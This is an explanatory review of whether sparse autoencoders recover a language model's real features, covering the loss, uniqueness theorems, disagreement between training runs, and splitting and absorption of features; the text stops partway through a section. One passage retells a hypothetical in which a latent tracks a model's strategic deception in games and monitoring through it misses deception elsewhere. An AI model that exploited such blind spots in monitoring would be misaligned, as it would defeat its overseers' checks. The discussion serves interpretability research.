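# Whether sparse reconstruction finds a language model's real features

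## What a sparse autoencoder is trained to do, and what a "real feature" could be

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It rebuilds each internal state by adding together a few directions from a long learned list. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a network does by the computations inside it. Researchers hope that the learned directions are the model's features, meaning the variables or concepts that the model itself represents or uses. But training rewards the SAE only for rebuilding states accurately from few directions, and an SAE that does this well may not have found the model's features.

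### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. An activation may have 512 entries in a small model and many thousands in a large one. The individual entries, called neurons, were the obvious place to look for features. Some do respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

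The usual explanation starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write an activation x as a sum:

x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is the feature's value on the current token. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reduce the hypothesis to two claims, that concepts combine when their vectors add and that the scale of a vector is the intensity of its concept. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Another argument is that a typical layer begins with a linear map, so a neuron in the next layer can detect a feature in one step if that feature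 lies along a direction, and needs more steps if it does not. The hypothesis allows feature values to depend on the text in any nonlinear way, and requires only the step from values to vector to be linear. Researchers disagree about whether all or only some of a model's concepts take this form.

A model with more features than dimensions will have polysemantic neurons, because it has to store the features along directions that are not all at right angles, an arrangement called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with three features in a plane, along directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with a positive value t, measuring the activation along the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. The two false readings are interference, caused by the overlap between directions. A ReLU, which turns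 negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, removes both, so the recovery is exact. But if all three features take the same value at once, their vectors cancel and the activation is the same as if nothing were active, so no decoder can tell these two states apart.

Superposition therefore works when features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one token. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so larger spaces can hold many more of them than the plane can.

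### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If activations are sparse sums of many directions, one can try to undo the sum. An SAE does this with a single hidden layer, usually much wider than the activation. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used and that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, took as their baseline, it has two steps:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

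x̂ = Dz + b

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts an offset b from the activation, multiplies by a matrix E, adds a second offset c that acts as a set of thresholds, and applies the ReLU. The result z is a list of n numbers, most of them zero. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each number in z by the matching column of the matrix D and adds the results to give the rebuilt activation x̂. Each latent has a direction (a column of D) and an activation value (a number in z). The columns of D together form the dictionary. Much of the literature calls latents "features", which assumes the point in doubt. Sharkey and colleagues note that many researchers now say "latent" because "feature" already has too many meanings.

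Training adjusts E, D and the offsets to make the following loss small, on average over millions or billions of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is an L1 sparsity penalty, whose weight λ the researcher chooses. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that the dictionary directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by stretching the directions and shrinking the values, with no gain in sparsity.

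Gao and colleagues prefer another version, TopK, which keeps the k largest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero. This lets the researcher set the sparsity directly. The loss is then only the reconstruction error, which avoids a side effect of the L1 penalty, that it pulls every positive value towards zero. They used TopK to train an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

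Two numbers summarise how well a trained SAE does its task. L0 is the average number of latents active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. Explained variance is one minus the ratio of the average reconstruction error to the variance of the activations. That variance is the error from always predicting the mean activation, so doing this scores 0, while a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

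A small case shows the parts at work. Take activations with three entries, a dictionary of five directions, and offsets of zero in the decoder:

d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (0, 0, 1), d₄ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), d₅ = (0, 0.6, 0.8)

The activation to rebuild is x = (3.4, 3.7, 2.0). Several codes come close or succeed:

| Active latents and their values | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Sum of values |
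|---|---|---|---|
| d₃: 2.0, d₄: 5.0 | (3.0, 4.0, 2.0) | 0.25 | 7.0 |
| d₁: 0.625, d₃: 2.0, d₄: 4.625 | (3.4, 3.7, 2.0) | 0 | 7.25 |
| d₁: 3.4, d₂: 3.7, d₃: 2.0 | (3.4, 3.7, 2.0) | 0 | 9.1 |

The code with two latents misses by 0.4 in the first entry and 0.3 in the second, so its squared error is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. If every activation in a dataset with mean zero had this length and this error, L0 would be 2 and explained variance would be 1 − 0.25/29.25, or about 0.99. Among these three codes, the one with two latents has the lowest loss when λ is above 1, and the second has the lowest loss when λ is below 1. With k fixed at 2, no pair of directions does better than the first row. So even with the dictionary held constant, which latents are active depends on the λ or k that the researcher picked.

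Choosing which latents to activate is harder than the table suggests. The inner products of x with the five directions are 3.4, 3.7, 2.0, 5.0 and 3.82. Keeping the two largest would activate d₄ at 5.0 and d₅ at 3.82, with a squared error of about 8. The 3.82 on d₅ is interference from the overlap between directions. An encoder with its own weights can learn to keep that latent at zero.

### Why sparsity looked promising

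In 1996, Olshausen and Field's *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* treated an image patch as a weighted sum of basis functions. It minimised squared error plus a penalty for spreading activity over many coefficients, which is almost the same loss that a sparse autoencoder minimises. Olshausen and Field conjectured that natural images have sparse structure, so that any one image can be described by a few descriptors out of a large set. On artificial images built from known components, the algorithm recovered those components, including ones that were not at right angles. On patches from ten photographs of the American northwest, it produced small, oriented, edge-like patterns similar to the receptive fields of simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex. Principal component analysis, the standard method for finding the directions of greatest variance,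 had not produced such patterns.

That second result could be checked against evidence outside the objective, because physiologists had measured the receptive fields independently. Work on language models inherited the method without comparable independent measurements. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) studied dictionaries with more elements than the input has dimensions, as superposition requires. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace SAEs directly to this tradition.

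Superposition was the reason to expect sparse structure inside a network. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five synthetic features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, meaning each feature was absent four times in five, it stored four features in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. This showed that training can produce superposition, and that whether it does depends on sparsity. The researchers thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

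The next year two groups tried the inverse operation on language models. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They chose SAEs over stronger dictionary-learning algorithms partly because a powerful iterative method might recover structure that the model cannot access, whereas an SAE is about as powerful as one of the model's own layers.

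One of their latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent is active. When they removed the latent's contribution, the model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, yielded a latent whose activity correlated with the first latent's at 0.91. To see whether such cases were typical, one of the team scored 162 latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The median latent scored 12, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the scorer could not form a hypothesis about it. Scores from one team member are weak evidence for a general claim, though automated scoring by a language model agreed. The team also ran the method on a copy of the transformer with shuffled weights. They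 still found latents for single tokens but could make little sense of the others, so the text alone does not explain every latent in the original dictionary.

Cunningham and colleagues studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, small open models with several layers. Descriptions written by a language model predicted the activity of the autoencoders' latents better than they predicted the activity of neurons, random directions or principal components. This advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the final one. They also found a latent for apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowered the model's score for a following "s", as one would expect if the latent helps to complete "let's".

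Neither group had shown that the latents were the model's features. Bricken and colleagues explicitly took no position on whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they thought the match between their two transformers favoured the first view.

### Three meanings of "real feature"

Researchers have no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three. "Any function of the input" is too broad because it includes mixtures such as cat plus car. "Any property that humans understand" leaves too much out, since a network that predicts protein folding may rely on a chemical structure that no chemist yet understands. They worked with "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron", and conceded that this is slightly circular. *Causality is Key for Interpretability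 Claims to Generalise* (2026) still lists neurons, linear directions and parts of circuits among the things researchers call features. Sorting these meanings by the test each one implies is more useful for judging an SAE.

A real feature may be a *generating direction*, one of the vectors whose sum produced the data. Cunningham and colleagues aim to find features of this kind. They suppose that activations are sparse sums of unknown vectors, and they want a dictionary with a close match for each one. Testing this requires comparing the dictionary with the true vectors. Olshausen and Field could do that for their artificial images because they had made the images themselves. Nobody has the true vectors for a trained language model, and they may not exist, since the model computes its activations by matrix multiplications and nonlinear steps rather than by selecting vectors from a fixed list.

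A real feature may instead be a *used variable*, a quantity that the model's later computation reads from the activation and acts on. We can test for one by changing the quantity, running the rest of the model, and checking whether the output changes as predicted. The Arabic latent passed such a test. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, adds that a true feature should be atomic, because changing a mixture of two directions that the model uses would also change the output. An effect on the output is therefore good evidence that the model uses something in that direction, but much weaker evidence that the direction itself is the unit it uses.

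Lastly, people often use "real feature" to mean a *recognised concept*, something a person can name. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defines concepts through descriptions in ordinary language. The natural test of a description is whether it predicts when the latent is active, which automated interpretability scores measure. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) objects that a latent with a good description need not function in the model as the concept functions in human thought.

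A latent can match a concept people recognise without matching a variable the model uses. Heimersheim gives a hypothetical case in *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features…*. Researchers train an SAE on a language model's activations while the model plays the strategy games Civilization and Risk, and they find a latent that corresponds to strategic deception. The SAE learns this latent because deceptive moves in these games happen to cluster along one direction, so a single latent can reconstruct them. But the deception stems from a variable for power dynamics, and no later layer uses a deception variable. Anyone who relies on the latent to monitor the model will miss deception in other settings, where the power-dynamics variable is still active but the activations don't cluster along that direction.

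Squared error weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it, regardless of what the model does with that variation. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for the neighbourhood of one direction. The activations varied a great deal along that direction, so errors there added a lot to the loss. Yet the model's output barely changed when Braun and colleagues replaced the activations' values along it with values from other inputs, at every token except the first.

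Reconstruction error and sparsity are proxies. Both can be computed without knowing a single feature, but a perfect score can be uninformative. Gao and colleagues observe that an SAE with unlimited latents and k = 1 could give each activation its own latent, reconstructing everything exactly while revealing no structure. Of the three kinds of real feature, generating directions have the most direct link to the loss, because minimising the loss means finding a sparse sum and, under suitable conditions on the data, only one dictionary supplies it. The loss has no term for used variables or recognised concepts. Low error and few active latents are evidence of either only if there is some further fact about how trained models store what they use, or about how people's concepts line up with the statistics of activations. The case for the method depends on which of the three the training objective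 is a good proxy for, and under what conditions.

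## When the objective has only one answer

Suppose a model's activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. Training an SAE on them can reveal those directions only if no other dictionary reconstructs the activations as accurately from as few latents. A dictionary is identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely, up to the order and scale of its directions. The codes (the lists of latent values) must also be unique, because researchers use them to tell which features are present on a given token.

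### When a sparse code is unique

The theory is simplest when the dictionary D is known and only the code is unknown. A code is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are non-zero. If two k-sparse codes z and z′ give the same activation, then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. So k-sparse codes are unique if every set of up to 2k directions is linearly independent. The earlier dictionary of five directions fails this condition for k = 2, since d₁ + d₄ and 1.6d₁ + 0.8d₂ both equal (1.6, 0.8, 0).

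Low mutual coherence is one guarantee of uniqueness. The mutual coherence μ of a dictionary, whose directions all have length 1, is the largest absolute inner product between any two of them. It is 0 when all the directions are at right angles. Suppose that a nonzero 2k-sparse vector w, such as the difference between two k-sparse codes with the same reconstruction, satisfies Dw = 0. Let wᵢ be its largest entry in absolute value. The inner product of Dw with the direction dᵢ is 0, and it is also the sum of wᵢ and at most 2k − 1 other terms, each at most μ|wᵢ| in absolute value. Those terms can cancel wᵢ only if (2k − 1)μ ≥ 1. Every k-sparse code is therefore unique when (2k − 1)μ < 1.

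This guarantee covers too few active latents for SAEs. By the Welch bound, any 4,096 directions in a 768-dimensional space have a coherence of at least 0.033, so the guarantee stops at 15 active latents even for the best possible dictionary. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained SAEs of this size with 40 active latents. The guarantee is pessimistic because it allows for the worst case, in which every overlap is as large as possible and they all add up.

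The restricted isometry property concerns whole sets of directions instead of pairs. A dictionary has it at level δ if every k-sparse code z satisfies

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

This property means that any k directions are close enough to right angles that adding them up roughly preserves length. If it holds for 2k-sparse vectors with δ below 1, then k-sparse codes are unique, because D(z − z′) has length zero only if z = z′. It also limits the effect of errors, since two k-sparse codes whose reconstructions lie within ε of each other differ by at most ε/√(1 − δ). Random directions have this property with high probability when the space has enough dimensions. Nobody can check it directly for a trained dictionary of realistic size, because there are far too many sets of directions to test.

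An SAE has to learn both the dictionary and the codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. For some dictionaries, every continuous encoder can be replaced by another that is equally accurate but activates different latents on a non-negligible share of inputs.

They also give conditions under which two separately trained SAEs must nearly agree. Both must rebuild almost every activation with an error of at most ε. The restricted isometry property must hold for the latents that are active on any two inputs taken together, which researchers can estimate from data. No two latents may always occur together, and the values within each active set must vary freely. Then, after reordering the latents and flipping signs where necessary,

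‖D − D′‖ ≤ ε_D and ‖z − z′‖ ≤ ε_z

and both bounds shrink to zero as ε does. The theorem compares two SAEs with each other. It assumes nothing about true features, so it leaves open whether the dictionary on which they agree contains any.

### When an SAE recovers the true directions

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume that true features exist and write the activation as x = Wf, where the columns of W are the true directions w₁ to wₘ and f lists the feature values. Each feature is independently zero with probability S and positive otherwise. Their SAE has no offsets or L1 penalty and uses the same weights to encode and decode, so z = ReLU(Dᵀx) and x̂ = Dz.

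They prove that as S approaches 1, setting D = W minimises the loss and gives z = f, apart from the order of the latents and any unused ones. This requires at least as many latents as features, and non-positive interference (wᵢ · wⱼ ≤ 0 for every pair). If there are exactly as many latents as features, this is the only solution. When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes all interference, as it did for the three directions at 120 degrees. As S approaches 1, inputs with two or more active features become too rare to matter.

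When such inputs are common, the SAE fails to recover the true features even if it reconstructs the activations. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, the true directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the feature values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns the code (0.5, 0.2, 0). This code reconstructs the activation exactly, but the second feature's value is 0.2 instead of 1.0, and the third's is 0 instead of 0.8. No encoder could avoid this, because both sets of values produce the same activation.

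Non-positive interference is also a strong assumption, because a p-dimensional space can contain at most 2p non-zero vectors with no positive inner product between any two. Under this assumption, an activation with 768 entries could hold at most 1,536 features, but superposition was appealing because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with dimension.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, allow the encoder and decoder to have separate weights. They replace the loss L with an approximation L̃ that counts only inputs on which exactly one feature is active:

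L̃ = M₁‖w₁ − Dσ(Ew₁)‖² + … + Mₘ‖wₘ − Dσ(Ewₘ)‖²

Here σ is the ReLU or TopK step, and Mᵢ is the probability that feature i is active alone, multiplied by its mean squared value when active. If each feature is active with probability at most q, the average number of active features per token is at most mq. When mq is no more than 1, L and L̃ differ by at most (mq)²C, where C is the largest squared error on any activation. At mq = 1 this bound equals C, which is no restriction. The bound becomes informative when most tokens have no active feature. For example, at mq = 0.1 the difference is at most 1 per cent of C.

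The true directions make L̃ nearly zero if they overlap little enough, but they are not the only solution. L̃ is zero whenever wᵢ = Dσ(Ewᵢ) for every feature. For example, if two features lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), a ReLU SAE with encoder rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and decoder directions (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3) encodes them as (2, 1) and (1, 2) and reconstructs both exactly. Both latents are active for both features, and neither decoder direction matches a true one. A limit of one active latent would exclude this solution. In an experiment with four features, Tang and colleagues also obtained almost zero loss from directions that matched none of the true ones.

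Training can also stop at a spurious minimum, a point where the loss could be lower but small adjustments don't reduce it. Tang and colleagues take the same two features and allow only one latent to be active at a time. Suppose the first latent has encoder weights (1, 1) and direction (½, ½), and the second is never active. The first latent then has the value 1 for either feature and rebuilds each as (½, ½), with a squared error of ½. Adjusting only its encoder or only its decoder doesn't reduce the error, and the inactive latent receives no training signal. Gradient descent therefore stays there, with one latent that mixes two features, although a perfect solution exists. This helps explain why restarting inactive latents during training works.

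Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove recovery for a training procedure rather than for the minimum of a loss. They model activations as non-negative sums of a few features, with more features than dimensions. Their procedure, bias adaptation, keeps adjusting each latent's threshold so that the latent is rarely active but never permanently inactive. They prove that the procedure recovers every feature if the data follow this model and meet some further conditions. A practical variant, trained on activations from the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, matched the best available reconstruction at each level of sparsity and learned latents that were more consistent across runs than those of the comparison methods. The proof does not cover that experiment, since nobody knows whether a language model's activations follow the assumed model.

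In all these results, the researcher fixes the dictionary's size in advance, but Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) let it vary in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that m directions, with at most k active at once, describe every activation exactly, that the restricted isometry property holds, and that every combination of k features occurs with sufficiently varied values. Then no other dictionary can describe all activations with fewer than k active latents, and a smaller dictionary needs at least 2k. They illustrate this with the invented word "sidewalktree". Merging "sidewalk" and "tree" saves a word when both are present, but describing a tree on its own then takes the merged word plus another to cancel the sidewalk.

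### What the loss imposes on any data

The theorems so far assume that true features generated the data. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) drops that assumption and asks what must hold at any minimum of the L1 loss, for any activations. He assumes that each activation receives the best possible code, so his results don't account for the encoder's limits.

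One condition links the angle between two latents to how they occur together. Centre each latent's values on zero and scale them so that the lowest is −1. At a minimum, the negative of the cosine between the two directions must lie within the range of values that one latent takes while the other is off. Independent sparse latents cover a wide enough range to meet this condition at any angle. Two latents that are never off together don't cover the lower end of the range, so they violate the condition if their directions are close. Dorrell tested about 3,700 latents of a GPT-2 SAE and found no violations among 14 million pairs on the kind of text the SAE was trained on, but did find violations on code and on French and German Wikipedia. Regularities among latents can therefore come from the training objective, so finding them is not by itself evidence about the language model.

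He also says that once the dictionary is large enough, the best dictionary gives a separate latent to every ray along which data lie, measured from the decoder's offset. If two latents together rebuild an activation, a third latent that points straight at it can rebuild it just as well with a smaller sum of values, and so with a lower L1 penalty. Two features that often occur together in fixed proportion would therefore get a third latent for their sum. The loss would then have a well-defined minimum, but the latents at that minimum would not be a list of the features.

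The width of the dictionary therefore matters. Cui and colleagues prove uniqueness only when there are as many latents as features. Peng and colleagues' theorem does not rule out a larger dictionary with at least as many active latents as the true one. Researchers do not know how many features a language model has, so they cannot set the width to match.

### Assumptions that real activations break

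The guarantees of Cui and colleagues and Tang and colleagues apply when tokens rarely have more than one active feature, and most of the uniqueness results need exact or nearly exact reconstruction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs with 64 active latents on ten language models and found that the SAEs left 12 to 33 per cent of the variance unexplained after they set aside the single direction of greatest variance. If one feature per token were enough, 64 latents should have left almost no variance unexplained. Features also depend on one another. For example, a text about labradors is always about dogs. Such dependence leads SAEs to split and merge features.

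The encoder is another weak point, because its single, nearly linear step may fail to tell active latents from interference. Nelson and colleagues tested how much this matters on noiseless artificial data built from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time. They trained several SAEs that differed only in the random seed and let latents take negative values, as the data did.

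After one-to-one matching, the dictionaries from different seeds were close, with an average cosine of 0.935, but the codes differed. Of the latents active in at least one of two runs on a given input, only 49 per cent were active in both. This overlap rose to 91 per cent when the researchers computed new codes from the same dictionaries with orthogonal matching pursuit, a slower algorithm that adds one direction at a time, so the encoder had caused most of the disagreement. An SAE whose encoder refines its codes over five steps, trained with an added penalty for directions that are too similar, reached 99.7 per cent.

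On activations from Pythia-160M, the improved encoder did not increase agreement across seeds. It had the lowest reconstruction error of the four designs, but its codes overlapped by 37.5 per cent, compared with 39.8 per cent for an ordinary TopK SAE. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to difficulties in training.

### One direction with infinitely many reconstructions

The solution may not be unique even when the data are very simple. In the middle layers of the models Delisle and Tan studied, 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance lay along one direction, the first principal component. The cause is massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few entries of the vector at a few token positions. Squared error then depends mostly on how well the SAE reconstructs positions along that direction.

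Suppose that every activation is a positive multiple av of one direction v with length 1. Pick any direction u at right angles to v and any angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, and place a latent on either side of v:

d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

If both latents take the value a/(2 cos θ), their components along u cancel and their components along v add up to av, so the reconstruction is exact. For example, when θ is 60 degrees, cos θ is ½, so 3v is reconstructed when each latent has the value 3. A standard encoder can compute these values because each is a constant multiple of the activation's inner product with v.

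Every choice of θ and u works equally well. If two runs choose u and u′ at right angles to each other, any latent from one run has an inner product of cos²θ with any latent from the other, which is 0.25 at 60 degrees and 0.03 at 80. Both SAEs reconstruct the data exactly but share no latents. The sparsity limit must allow at least two active latents, because a single active latent can reconstruct the data exactly only if it is v. If a can also be negative, the construction needs four latents, with two active at a time.

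TopK training doesn't favor any of these solutions over the others because it doesn't penalize the size of the values. An L1 penalty favors the solution whose values have the smallest sum. The two latents' values sum to a/cos θ, which is 6 for 3v at 60 degrees, while a single latent along v has a value of 3. Delisle and Tan prove that non-negative values on directions of length 1 always sum to at least the length of the activation they rebuild, and that they reach this minimum only if every active latent points along the activation.

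The same arithmetic complicates tests that remove a latent to see whether it matters. Removing one of the pair at 60 degrees leaves a squared error of a², the same as removing both. At wider angles, removing one leaves a larger error than removing both, because nothing cancels the remaining latent's component perpendicular to u. A latent can therefore appear vital to the model even though its direction arose by chance in training.

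### Do separate runs agree?

If the loss has one answer and training finds it, runs with different random seeds should produce the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* (2025). Delisle and Tan report that Paulo and Belrose found only about 30 per cent of latents were shared between runs on Llama-3-8B. SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents between runs than TopK SAEs of similar sparsity.

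Delisle and Tan wanted to know whether the latents that matter most are the most reproducible. They trained TopK SAEs with several seeds on 5 million tokens for each model, and counted a latent as shared if some latent in the other run had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it, an angle of about 45 degrees or less. They then ranked latents by how much the language model's loss rose when they removed each one from the reconstruction. For four of the models, the results were:

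| Model | Variance along the main direction | Whole dictionary shared | Top 50 shared | Top 50 shared, main direction handled separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

In GPT-2 and Qwen, the most important latents were the least reproducible, as expected from the rank-one argument. For the last column, the researchers removed the main direction from the activations before training and added it back to the output, and most of the disagreement among the top latents disappeared. In a separate experiment on GPT-2, they kept the direction in and added an L1 penalty to the TopK loss. Sharing among the top 50 latents rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, while sparsity and the error outside the main direction changed by less than 1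 per cent. This is good evidence that the loss had left those latents undetermined.

This explains only part of the disagreement, because sharing across whole dictionaries stayed between 44 and 68 per cent after the researchers removed the main direction. The loss also affects sharing. Across seven models, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty shared 69 to 85 per cent of their latents, while TopK SAEs shared 46 to 66 per cent.

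Even when a loss has a unique minimum, training will give different dictionaries if there is too little data to locate it. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They matched latents one to one, first by encoder and then by decoder, and counted a pair as shared only if both matchings produced it and both cosines were at least 0.7. For Gemma-2-2B with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that sets the budget per batch instead of per token, the shared fraction rose from 2.2 to 16.9 and then 28.9 per cent. For a ReLU SAE it rose from 28.4 to 47.3 per cent. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so good reconstruction did not show that the latents had settled.

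These percentages need to be compared with the agreement between two runs that both use the full 500 million tokens but have different seeds, since those runs might also disagree. The percentages may also overstate the method's consistency. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same random weights. Their convergence theorem does not show that runs with different seeds would agree, because it assumes identifiability. If the loss has several equally good minima, more data will not determine which one a run reaches.

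Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, looked for instability within a single SAE. If a code is a list of the features present, then "yellow shovel" should keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". They built 200 sequences of phrases by adding up to five adjectives to a noun, and compared which latents were active on the noun. Typically, 20 to 60 per cent of the latents active for the bare noun switched off, and the share grew with each added adjective. On artificial data made from known directions, sufficiently wide SAEs largely kept the expected latents.

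This result is weaker evidence about uniqueness than the comparisons between runs are. By the time a language model has processed "shovel", attention has mixed in information from "yellow", so the features at that position may really have changed. The result still counts against reading a code as a simple list of concepts.

### Disagreement when true features exist

Disagreement between runs does not show that a model has no true features. Nelson and colleagues built true directions into their artificial data, and separate runs still activated different latents. The rank-one case has exactly one true direction, yet perfect SAEs can differ in every latent. The runs do share a subspace there, since v is a combination of the latents in each. Delisle and Tan report that Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found something similar in trained SAEs, where individual latents often do not recur but the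 subspaces they span largely do. That pattern suggests that the activations have stable structure and that the loss does not determine which directions should describe it.

Peng and colleagues propose another reason why SAEs can differ even if there is a fixed set of true features, which they call atomic features. They argue that a dictionary too small to hold all of these features should recover the most common ones first. In their theorem, a dictionary with n latents recovers a feature if the feature's frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features beyond the n most common. They assume that the dictionary is nearly optimal, that the sparsity setting is suitable, and that the features do not always occur together. SAEs of different sizes, or trained on different texts, would then share the features that are common in both settings and differ in the rest.

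They tested this on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, using 90 million texts and SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70 per cent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, again at a cosine of 0.7. When SAEs were trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 per cent of their directions matched. At most 15 per cent of principal components matched, and usually almost none did, so similarity between the collections does not easily explain the overlap.

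These numbers support the idea of a stable core, but the theorem guarantees much less. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², the theorem covers on the order of √n features, which is 64 for 4,096 latents and far fewer than 70 per cent of them. The activations also came from embedding models, not from the inner layers of a language model that predicts text.

Researchers can narrow down why training runs learn different dictionaries by changing one thing at a time. If adding an L1 penalty makes the runs agree without worsening reconstruction, the original loss had several equally good solutions. If a better encoder makes them agree, the problem was the original encoder's codes, and if more data makes them agree, the training set was too small. If the runs still disagreed after all of these changes, that would be stronger evidence that no single sparse dictionary fits,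 though training might still be getting stuck in local optima.

Agreement between runs is a necessary but weak condition for recovering the true features. Delisle and Tan got two runs on Pythia-1.4B to share 93 per cent of their latents by using a very heavy penalty, but the SAEs left more than half of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. Even an accurate dictionary that every run reproduces may reflect only how the activations are distributed. In Heimersheim's strategy-game example, every seed could find the deception latent even though the model uses no such variable.

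## How the loss splits, absorbs and mixes features

Even if a model's features are sparse and linear, a wrong dictionary can have a lower loss than the true one when features depend on one another, as features for "elephant" and for words starting with E would. An SAE can use these dependencies to reconstruct the same activations with fewer active latents, which leads to splitting and absorption. If it has too few latents to represent each feature separately, it can also lower its error by mixing several features into one latent, which is called hedging.

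### Splitting

When a wider SAE is trained on the same activations, several narrower latents often replace one broad latent. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a wider SAE, separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text replaced it. Their 512-latent SAE also had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, while their 16,384-latent SAE had one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that the model has many fine-grained features, and that a narrow SAE summarizes them coarsely.

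Till offers a different explanation in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*. The model may have one feature for the word "the" and others for mathematical prose and topology. These features often occur together, so using a single latent for the combination makes the code sparser. On this account, a wider SAE splits latents because it has room for more combinations, and the splits are not evidence of how fine-grained the model's features are.

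An SAE can learn latents for combinations of features before it has covered every true feature. Suppose each active latent adds 0.1 to the loss, and missing a feature adds an error of 1. A latent for a rare, missing feature reduces the loss by 0.9 whenever that feature occurs. A latent for a common pair reduces it by 0.1 whenever the pair occurs, because one active latent replaces two. Using a spare latent for the pair therefore lowers the average loss more if the pair is more than nine times as common as the rare feature.

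Till proposed a penalty on dictionary directions that are far from perpendicular to each other. If the true features are nearly perpendicular, the penalty should remove latents that combine features without making reconstruction much worse. A commenter on the post tried this with 8,192 latents on a one-layer model. The reconstruction score fell from 0.846 to 0.828, and L0 rose from about 17 to about 18. These small changes fit Till's account, but they come from a single quick run that did not test whether the new latents were closer to the model's features.

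### Does any width give the right units?

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask moved latents from one SAE into another to see what a wider SAE adds. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 small. For each latent in the 1,536-latent SAE, they looked for the closest match in the 768-latent SAE, then measured how the smaller SAE's error changed when they added the larger SAE's latent to it.

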